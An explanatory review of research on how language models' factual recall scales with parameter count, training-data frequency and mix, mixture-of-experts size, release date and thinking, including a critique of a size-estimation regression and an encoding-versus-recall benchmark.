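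| Facts stored | Accuracy if questions follow mentions | Accuracy if every fact is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 67% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 78% | 1% |
| 100 million | 89% | 10% |

Every tenfold increase adds 11 points in the middle column but multiplies the score by ten in the last. Li loosely describes the number of facts above a frequency cutoff as growing logarithmically, when it is the share of mentions that grows that way. His test could also produce a straight line for another reason. It groups its 1,400 questions into seven equal tiers of obscurity. If each tier is rarer than the one before by the same factor, each tenfold increase in size should let a model answer about the same number of additional tiers. The scores of released models do roughly follow such a line, but this may be partly because of how he chose the questions.

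The error rate also depends on the exponent α. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured an α of 1.23 for the number of scholarly works on different concepts. When α is above 1 and the list of facts is very long, the share of mentions that a model misses falls in proportion to K^(−(α−1)). At α = 1.23, storing ten times as many facts would therefore remove about 41% of the model's errors. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reports a similar pattern in training, where the error fell as a power of model size when some facts were much more common than others, but not when all were equally common.

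Smith and colleagues add a different reason why rare facts are hard to recall. A model has to represent more facts than it has separate dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere with one another. In their account, a model recalls a fact when its signal, which grows with the number of mentions, exceeds the interference, which shrinks as the model grows. They describe the result with an S-curve:

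score = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on a topic, and α (no longer the Zipf exponent), β and γ are fitted constants. The researchers chose the S-curve because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, and they don't claim to derive it from the theory. Near the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in parameters raises the score by about α/4, but near the bottom or top it raises the score much less. This may be why DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead over Flash was so much smaller on TriviaQA than on FACTS Parametric, since both models were probably close to the top of the curve on TriviaQA.

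### Facts that help to predict other facts

Most real facts are less random than the invented biographies. Lu and colleagues found that a model could sometimes give the correct longitude of a company it had never seen, because the company's name included a region. It could also roughly guess a company's capital, since an investment company usually has more than a fruit shop. Storing such facts takes fewer bits than the number of possible values suggests, so a model can answer more questions than the 2-bit limit seems to allow.

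It is less clear whether models also save space on facts that follow from one another. Lu and colleagues found that learning the same facts in both directions, from company to representative and from representative to company, took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. Basareh and colleagues got a different result for symmetric relations, such as being siblings. These facts needed smaller models than random facts did when all the main training settings were tuned, but the saving disappeared when only the learning rate and batch size were tuned. Models can apparently learn to use such connections, but may not do so under ordinary training.

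Web text also makes storage less efficient because it spells names in several ways, contradicts itself, and often mentions a fact only in passing. The 2-bit figure is therefore most useful as an approximate upper limit for facts that are hard to predict, and is a poor guide to how many facts a particular model has learned. The figure also comes from models with at most half a billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 3,200 times as many, and applying the figure to a model of that size assumes that capacity keeps growing in proportion to parameter count.

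## Pretraining experiments that vary model size and data

Researchers pretrained many small models on ordinary text and found that, for a fixed amount of compute, the best model for factual questions is larger and trained on less text than the best model for programming. This is some of the most direct evidence that recall depends on model size. Other experiments show that recall also depends heavily on how often a fact appears in the training data.

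### How to read an IsoFLOP curve

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Training compute is C ≈ 6NT, where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens, so with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, N times T must be about 10¹⁸. An IsoFLOP curve plots loss against model size for models trained with the same budget. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, so lower is better.

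The losses in this example are invented, but the sizes and tokens fit the budget:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss on factual questions | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6.3 billion | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| 320 million | 3.1 billion | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| 640 million | 1.6 billion | 1.14 | 0.48 |

Both curves are U-shaped, because the smallest model has too few parameters and the largest has seen too little text. A parabola through each curve's three points, with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches its minimum at about 343 million parameters for factual questions and 269 million for code. In this example, the best model for facts is 28% larger than the best model for code and is trained on 2.9 billion tokens instead of 3.7 billion.

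### Facts and code at nine compute budgets

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, fitted curves like these to real models. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and evaluated them on 19 datasets. The factual datasets came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, the MMLU subjects that mainly test knowledge, and SQuAD, a reading test whose passages they removed. The code datasets included HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions.

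They compared the best model size for each dataset with the size given by a formula that Meta had fitted for its Llama 3 models using loss on general text. They call a skill capacity-hungry if its best size is larger than the formula's, and data-hungry if it is smaller. To guard against chance patterns, they drew their conclusions from nine of the datasets and then checked them on the other ten.

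In both groups, all the factual datasets were capacity-hungry (favoring more parameters) and all the code datasets were data-hungry (favoring more training data). One code dataset, SWE-bench, was so data-hungry at the two smallest budgets that its best model size fell outside the range trained, so the study left it out of the averages.

These results are about how to divide a compute budget. Both recall and code performance improved with more compute, so a developer who doubles both parameters and tokens should expect progress on both kinds of test.

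### Changing the data mix

The difference might reflect the original training data, which was 58% fact-rich documents, 20% code and 22% other text. If the models saw too little code, training on more tokens would help them on code tests. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of fact-rich documents from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to 82%, and trained 16 models on each mix at the smallest budget.

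A larger share of code in the training mix raised the best model size for code, and a larger share of factual text raised the best size for factual recall. When relevant text makes up more of the mix, training needs fewer total tokens to include enough of it, which leaves more of the compute budget for parameters.

However, the mix didn't explain the whole difference. When the share of factual documents in one mix equaled the share of code in another, the best model for facts was still larger on average than the best model for code. The best size also rose faster with the share of factual documents than with the share of code. The researchers needed about 2.1 times as much code as factual text to make the two best sizes equal.

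Labelling documents by source is a weakness, because many "factual" documents must have had nothing to do with the test questions. But this probably makes the real difference larger than the measured one. If only some of the factual text was relevant, the relevant share was lower than the labels suggest, and a lower share should have made the best model smaller.

Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. This fits the earlier finding that the amount a model stores grows in proportion to its parameter count. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also reports this proportional growth.

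### The choice of validation set

Developers usually choose a model's size by measuring loss on a validation set, a sample of text kept out of training. Roberts and colleagues compared two samples of web text with a sample of code. At the smallest budget, with the original mix, the choice of sample changed the best size by more than 30%. With some of the other mixes, it changed the best size by almost 50%. The best size was larger for the web samples than for the code, as it was for the factual questions. A developer who relies on a validation set full of code may therefore unintentionally build a model that is too small for good recall.

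The effect was smaller at larger budgets but still above 10% at the three largest. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 3,000 times the compute of the largest budget here, and nobody has measured how much of the effect remains at that scale. IsoFLOP curves also become flatter as budgets grow, so choosing a slightly wrong size matters less.

The difference in best model size between facts and code was modest even in the small models. In the experiments with different data mixes, the average best sizes all fell roughly between 250 and 400 million parameters. The mix could matter more than the model size. Adding code to the mix improved performance on code more than moving to the next compute budget, which was two-thirds larger.

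### How far code can stand in for reasoning

Roberts and colleagues used code to represent reasoning because reasoning is hard to define, but programming also requires recall. A model has to remember function names and the rules of each language. The best model size was larger for tests that covered more programming languages. The researchers suggest this may be because rarer languages are harder to compress, but they didn't design the experiment to test that. If they are right, the important distinction may be between common patterns and rare details, and both facts and code contain some of each.

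The experiments with different mixes also used only the smallest budget, because repeating them at every budget would have required well over 1,000 more models. None of the models had reasoning training, so the results can't show how such training affects either skill.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics, and varied the number of experts from 8 to 256. If the number of experts used for each token stays fixed, adding experts raises total parameters without changing active parameters.

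Accuracy on TriviaQA kept rising as total parameters grew. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, it peaked near 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens, and then fell. Accuracy on two programming tests also rose and then fell in models with many active parameters. Models with more active parameters did better on GSM8K, even at equal pretraining loss, but not on TriviaQA.

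Nakamura and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K training problems. In a separate test, they had each model answer every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised GSM8K scores, but the models with the most total parameters still did worse than some smaller ones. So reinforcement learning did not remove the effect of how the pretraining budget was divided. The experiment is weaker evidence about recall, because the models were rewarded for solving word problems.

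Every model saw the same number of tokens, and Nakamura and colleagues expect the best size to be larger with more training text, so the drop on word problems doesn't mean that extra parameters are harmful in general. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, had already found a milder version of the pattern, in which adding experts kept improving memorisation while reasoning levelled off.

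This suggests that pretraining may explain some of the contrast between large general models and small models that reason well but know few facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained on about 113 tokens per total parameter, compared with about 21 for V4-Pro. Training a small model for a long time should favour problem-solving over recall, even before any reasoning training.

Two other papers are harder to reconcile with these results. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses many families of models and finds that MATH favours more tokens, while HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard favour more parameters. It presents this as agreeing with the division between knowledge and reasoning, but BIG-Bench Hard consists largely of reasoning puzzles. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of about 10 to 12 tokens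 per parameter whichever method the researchers used to select training data. At the smallest budget used by Roberts and colleagues, 11 tokens per parameter would mean a model with about 300 million parameters, in the middle of their range. But Roberts and colleagues found that changing the data mix moved the best model size, so their paper and this one disagree about how much data selection affects it.

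### How often a fact appears

A larger model can learn only the facts that appear in its training text, and most facts appear rarely. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters. They used software to identify the people, places and things named in each training document, then counted the documents relevant to each of thousands of questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

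BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when they had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when they had about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase in documents. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the model was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

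The counts are rough, because a document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions; 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. Still, the counts predicted accuracy on rare facts much better than counting every document that mentioned the person in the question, or every document that mentioned the answer.

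The researchers also checked whether questions about rare facts are harder for some other reason. They measured how well people answered questions from Natural Questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions weren't inherently harder.

### Removing documents and retraining

To test whether relevant documents in the training data improve accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters each. One was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and the other on C4 with about 30% removed. To choose what to remove, they grouped TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents, sampled 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to any sampled question.

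The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so removing the documents made little difference. This is good evidence that models learn common facts from the documents that mention them, but it doesn't show much about rare facts, which neither model had learned.

The comparison is imperfect because the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers tried to account for this by testing only questions whose documents they had removed, but a weaker model would score lower on those too. They could have measured this effect by also comparing the models on questions whose documents they had kept. The shorter training probably explains only a small part of the large drop on common facts.

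### Thresholds in knowledge acquisition

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* shows that models can learn facts from additional documents much more abruptly than BLOOM's smooth curve might suggest. Besides the experiment described earlier, with biographies of varying frequency, the researchers trained models on web text mixed with biographies that all appeared equally often. The last two figures for appearances are calculated from the others.

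| Parameters | Number of biographies | Share of training text | Appearances of each biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 320,000 | 20% | about 3,000 | near zero |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 20% | about 200 | near zero |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 30% | about 75 | near zero |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 40% | about 100 | 80% |

The 410-million-parameter model learned most of the biographies when it saw each one about 100 times and they made up 40% of the text. It learned almost nothing when it saw each one about 200 times but they made up only 20% of the text. Learning depended on how common a fact was relative to the rest of the training data. When a fact was too rare, training for longer barely helped.

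This follows from the trade-off described earlier, in which a model uses its limited capacity for whatever reduces its total error most. All the biographies in these experiments were equally common, so they became worth storing at about the same point. Real facts vary in frequency and become worth storing at different points, which could produce a smooth average like the one for BLOOM even if each fact has a sharp threshold.

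The theory predicts that if a set of facts is just below the threshold, removing some of them should improve recall, because the rest can then appear more often. The researchers confirmed this with a 410-million-parameter model. Its accuracy was near zero when they trained it on all 1.28 million biographies, but 40% when they kept only 56% of them. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was almost zero.

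They also tried rewriting facts more compactly. In an experiment with real Wikipedia biographies, they added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the biographies' total share of the text at 10%. Adding short entries equal to 30% of the original biographies' length multiplied the number of facts learned by 20.

Skills can have thresholds too. When the researchers ran a similar experiment on calculating the slope of a line between two points, small models again failed to learn the method unless examples of it were common enough. This weakens any simple contrast between facts that need scale and skills that don't, because a rare method may also need a larger model or better data.

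A check on released models used PopQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia subjects, and took page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models reached 60% accuracy on less popular subjects than smaller ones did. The rate of improvement differed between families, so parameter count alone couldn't predict how popular a subject had to be for a model to reach 60%.

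### Revised forecasts for rare facts

Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM on rare facts, using questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could read the relevant text. They also give a figure of 10¹⁵ elsewhere in the paper, and the estimate varied widely between models and datasets. Even the lower figure is more than 600 times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

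They also doubted that more data would help much, because a fivefold increase would bring only small gains and different collections of web text covered much the same facts. But the largest models at the time were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and DeepSeek-V4 was trained on more than 30 trillion, closer to a hundred times as many. If the number of relevant documents grew at the same rate, the trend for BLOOM would imply a gain of about 20 points without any increase in model size. Forecasts based on size alone were therefore probably too pessimistic.

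Smith and colleagues give a lower estimate. They asked models to list scholarly references on different topics and scored the lists for accuracy and relevance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. They estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take a model with tens of trillions of parameters, far more than Pro has but tens of thousands of times fewer than 10¹⁸. The two estimates concern different kinds of fact, so they aren't directly comparable.

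In the same tests, larger models recalled less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. However, Smith and colleagues didn't control any model's training data, and larger models often have better data as well as more parameters. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, conclude from a review of earlier work that failures on rare knowledge persist even though average performance has improved.

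## Regressions of factual accuracy on model size across released models

Most of the controlled experiments used small models. Another approach is to ask many released models the same factual questions and measure how well size predicts their scores. Li did this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026, later revised) and found that accuracy rises by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and that new models recall hardly more than older models of the same size. The 16-point figure depends heavily on how he chose the questions, but the finding that recall has barely improved at a given size has held up well.

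### Seven tiers of obscurity

Of the 1,400 questions Li collected, 557 came from Wikidata, GPT-5 wrote 401, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. He wrote or chose most of the rest by hand. GPT-5 was little use for writing hard questions, because about 82% of its questions ended up in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty he asked for.

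He sorted the questions into tiers using six "landmark" models ordered by size. A question belongs in tier 3, for example, if Qwen 3 32B answers it correctly but the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that every landmark missed. He dropped any question that a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one missed, which removed about 15% of the candidates.

| Tier | Landmark | Parameters | Example | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
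|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | Year the journal *Cancer* first appeared | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 points |
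| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | not published | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 7.7 points |
| 7 | none | – | Country of the mountain Tadekho Hill | 2.2 points |

A model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores. Wrong answers and declined questions score zero, and naming a researcher's field without supporting detail earns half a point. The revised results use 1,311 questions, because Li removed 89 that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key.

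### The fitted line

Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, so that anyone can check their size. They range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With N as the number of parameters in billions, the line is:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + 0.242

The regression line gives 69.1% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and the model scored 68.8%. The line's R² is 0.910, so it accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models.

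The overall gain of 15.9 points is the average of the gains in the seven tiers. Nearly every model answers the tier 1 questions correctly and almost none answer those in tier 7, so most of the gain comes from tiers 3 to 5. A test of only tier 4 questions would have given a slope almost twice as steep. The 15.9-point gain therefore applies to this mix of questions and would not carry over to SimpleQA or any other test.

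The high R² also partly reflects the wide range of sizes, since the largest model has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, which are mostly large, R² is only 0.667. Li also left out some models that declined unusually many questions or seemed to have lost knowledge in post-training. In a broader set of 100 open-weight models from another of his analyses, R² is 0.815, which leaves about twice the share of variation unexplained.

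Some of that variation must come from training data. Li found that a fact's frequency in text seems to matter more than its subject's fame. Among entities with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Few of the thousands of documents that name a famous bridge mention the year it opened. Founding years of journals were easier than the journals' prominence would predict, and those of towns were much harder.

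### Total and active parameters

For the mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41). This agrees with the controlled experiments, in which storage depended mainly on total parameters.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reanalysed the first version of the study in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and think the difference in R² exaggerates the contrast. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a quantity that varies so little can't explain much variation in anything else. When they compared how accurately Li's method recovered a model's size with each count, active parameters were only about 13% worse.

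The fitted lines give stronger evidence, which doesn't depend on R². Li fitted dense and mixture-of-experts models separately, and the slopes were almost the same. A mixture-of-experts model scores about 3 points higher than a dense model of the same size when size is measured in total parameters, and about 20 points higher when it is measured in active parameters. Gemma 3 12B, a dense model, scored 40.0%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, scored 74.8% with thinking off. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's inactive experts must store much of its factual knowledge, although better training data probably accounts for part of the gap.

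The 3-point advantage is slightly surprising, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixtures of experts store somewhat less knowledge per total parameter than dense models. The released mixtures are newer on average and may have been trained on better data.

### The Densing Law

Small models have improved quickly on many benchmarks. According to Sturb and LawrenceC, Xiao and colleagues measured this improvement in 2024 by comparing 29 open models with a reference family. They defined a model's capability density as the size a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the model's actual size. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they named the Densing Law. Li uses a figure of 3.5 months. Sturb and LawrenceC doubt the original statistics, partly because the reference models were very small.

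If the law held for facts, a model released 3.5 months after another of the same size should recall as much as a model twice as large. Li converted this into a monthly gain in accuracy:

1. Doubling a model's effective size adds log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, to the logarithm of its size.
2. Spread over 3.5 months, that is 0.0860 a month.
3. Among his 100 open models with known release dates, a tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by 0.1494.
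4. The predicted gain is therefore 0.0860 × 0.1494, or about 0.0129 a month, which is 15.4 percentage points a year.

He then fitted accuracy to size and release date together:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

β₂ is the monthly gain at a fixed size. It came out at 0.0013, a tenth of the prediction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. The interval includes zero and lies far below 0.0129.

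These results rule out rapid gains in how efficiently models store facts, but not slow ones. The size needed for a given score would halve about every 33 months at the central estimate, and about every 13 months at the upper end of the interval. When Li left size out of the regression, scores rose by 11 points a year, so newer open models know more, but mainly because they are larger.

Sturb and LawrenceC tested whether the result held up by giving each company and each model family its own baseline, removing the runs with thinking turned on, and dropping the open-weight landmark models. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, compared with a predicted 1.2 points a month. They add that the Densing Law was never meant to cover factual recall, so the study shows that the law doesn't extend to obscure facts but leaves open whether it holds elsewhere.

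### Facts compared with other tests

Li repeated the regression with scores that developers had published for other benchmarks. The yearly figures here are twelve times his monthly ones.

| Test | Models | R² with size alone | Yearly gain at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.520 | 24 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.689 | 10 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.705 | 7 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.904 | 0.4 points |
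| Li's questions | 93 | 0.910 | 1 point |

At a fixed model size, scores rose quickly on the tests that need the most reasoning and hardly at all on the two that ask for obscure facts. This is some of the most direct evidence that recall depends on scale more than problem-solving does. The comparison is limited because developers choose which scores to publish and how to run the tests, and only ten models had usable SimpleQA scores. The GPQA gain also includes the effects of every other improvement developers made over the period, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of reasoning training.

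MMLU scores rose by 7 points a year, even though most of the benchmark's questions need little calculation. Small models may have learned more of the common facts in textbooks while making no progress on rare ones. That would fit the frequency thresholds in the biography experiments.

Individual models can be far from the flat average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash again outscored a much larger predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, by 6 points. On Li's regression line, its score would be typical of a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, more than five times its actual size.

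This result also depends on how size is measured. With active instead of total parameters, accuracy rose by 0.0084 a month, or 10 points a year. Li considers this an artefact, because newer models are more often mixtures of experts and keep facts in all their experts. That is a good reason not to attribute the rise to denser storage. But active parameters largely determine the computation needed for each token, so models do seem to recall more facts for the same amount of computation.

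### Estimating the size of a closed model

Li turned the line around to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't publish them:

N = 10^((accuracy − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, for which the regression gives an estimated size of 10^((0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159), or 10^3.67, billion parameters. This is about 4.7 trillion, with a 90% prediction interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The interval is this wide because a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in size. If a model scores 8 points above or below the line for any reason, the regression will overestimate or underestimate its size by a factor of 3.2.

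Li checked the method on models of known size by leaving out one at a time, refitting the line and estimating the size of the one left out. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 28% were off by more than a factor of 2. The error is probably larger for GPT-5.5. Very few open models have even a trillion parameters, and GPT-5.5 scored higher than any open model in the study, so its estimate relies on extending the line beyond the data.

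Scoring choices change the estimated parameter count as much as statistical error does. The first version of the study deducted a point for each wrong answer and estimated 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 with thinking on. According to the paper, tier scores could fall below zero, but Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised negative scores to zero. This helped small models most, because they give many wrong answers to hard questions. After removing this floor and 131 doubtful questions, Sturb and LawrenceC got 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. They don't believe that estimate either, and present it as evidence that the method is unreliable.

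In a reply to them, Li agreed that his method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". He also said he had produced the paper, code and data in about four days with AI agents, and that nobody had reviewed them before he published. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and reports ranges. Its estimates are best read as comparisons of how much models can recall, in units of a typical open model, not of their size.

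### How far the ladder builds in the result

Li's finding that larger models score higher is partly circular, because Li used models of increasing size to choose the questions. If the ladder worked perfectly, each landmark would answer every question up to its own tier and none above it. The five open-weight landmarks would then score 14%, 29%, 43%, 57% and 71%, and a line through those scores would rise by 17 points per tenfold increase in size. The landmarks actually scored 17%, 34%, 47%, 55% and 74%. The spacing of the ladder therefore accounts for much of the 15.9-point slope.

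The ladder doesn't guarantee, however, that the other 88 models fall near the regression line. If knowledge had little to do with size, their scores would scatter widely, and they don't. A greater concern is that the filter removed questions on which a smaller landmark model beat a larger one. Many of those questions were probably ambiguous, but some may have been sound questions on which size didn't help, and removing them would raise the correlation. Leaving the landmark models out of the regression can't correct for this, because the questions stay the same.

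SimpleQA is a better check because its writers did not use a series of models of increasing size. Its R² of 0.904 suggests that the close relation between size and recall is real, although the regression includes only ten models.

### Models that know more than they say

Declining to answer can make a model look much smaller than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet, so much of the gap probably reflects caution. Similarly, the estimated size of Claude Opus falls from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

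The method greatly underestimated the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro when thinking was off. The model scored 60.1%, which corresponds to 181 billion parameters, about a ninth of its actual 1.6 trillion and far outside the prediction interval. It gave wrong answers to only 2% of the tier 5 questions, so it must have declined to answer nearly all of the ones it didn't get right. With thinking on, the estimate rose to 2.2 trillion.

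A growing tendency to decline questions probably isn't hiding a large gain in knowledge over time. A newer model that declined more often would score lower with the same knowledge, but the time trend was also close to zero in the first version of the study, which penalised wrong answers.

### Size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience provides another comparison, independent of Li's ladder. Jackson and colleagues plotted the accuracy of open-weight models against their total parameters and found that larger models were generally more accurate. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were more accurate than the smaller models. Size was a weaker predictor of the benchmark's index. Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less often when it lacked the answer.

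This supports the direction of Li's result, but Jackson and colleagues describe the pattern without giving a slope, so it can't confirm how much accuracy rises with size. Smith and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with size in their scholarly-reference test. None of these comparisons controlled training data, so they measure the combined effect of size and whatever tends to come with it.

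Jackson and colleagues suggest that size may explain Grok 4's high accuracy at launch, since Elon Musk, whose company developed the model, had said it has 3 trillion total parameters. Li estimates about 2 trillion, with an interval from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. Musk's figure falls within that interval, but the interval is wide enough to include most plausible values.

Jackson and colleagues plot only open-weight models against size, but closed models now have the highest scores. The sizes of those models haven't been published, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the rapid rise in the best accuracy came from more parameters.

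## Experiments that switch thinking on and off

Switching thinking on doesn't change a model's weights, so if the score rises, it can't be because the model has learned more facts. Experiments that compare answers to the same questions with and without thinking show that recent models store many facts they can't produce straight away, and that thinking helps them produce some of these. The benefit is large for facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and small for the most obscure facts, most of which the models probably never stored.

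### Encoding and recall

When a model gives a wrong answer, the fact may be missing from its weights, or the model may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, call these encoding failures and recall failures. To tell them apart, they built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and tested 13 models on it.

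One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test encoding, the researchers gave each model the article's text up to the bassist's name, typically about 100 words, and had the model continue it. In another version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. A fact counts as encoded if, with thinking off, the model is right in more than half of its eight attempts on at least one version.

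To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist in different words. The other two are reverse questions, which name the bassist and ask for the band. A model "knows" the fact only if it is right more than half the time on all four. Testing this with thinking on and off gives five profiles:

- Direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
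- Recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Recall failure: the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- Inference without encoding: the model fails the encoding test but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

The last column of this table is calculated from the others.

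| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding | Share of encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 0.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 69% |
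| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 74% |

GPT-5 encodes 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 fails to recall about a third of all the facts and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter. (The paper gives the range as 25–33% in one place and 26–34% in another.) In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts that failed the encoding test. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better use of stored facts.

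Thinking helped more with less popular subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the unpopular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 85% of the popular ones but only 63% of the unpopular ones. Thinking raised its recall by 11 points for popular facts and 20 points for unpopular ones.

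### How much of the gap comes from the test

The encoding test is easier to pass than the recall test, partly because of how the researchers score them. A model can pass the encoding test on either of two versions, but it has to answer all four recall questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each version and each question, it would be counted as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. Success on different questions about the same fact isn't independent, so the real effect must be smaller, but it probably accounts for some of the gap.

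The reverse questions raise another problem, because the encoding test checks only one direction. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that models store the two directions separately, so a model that can't name Bobby Paterson's band may have stored the fact only in the other direction. That would be a storage failure. Calderon and colleagues argue against this, because models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from four options. But a model could answer the multiple-choice version by recalling the bassist of each band listed, which needs only the direction it has already stored.

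Recall failures remain when the reverse questions are left out. GPT-5 failed the direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded, and thinking recovered 12 of those 17 percentage points.

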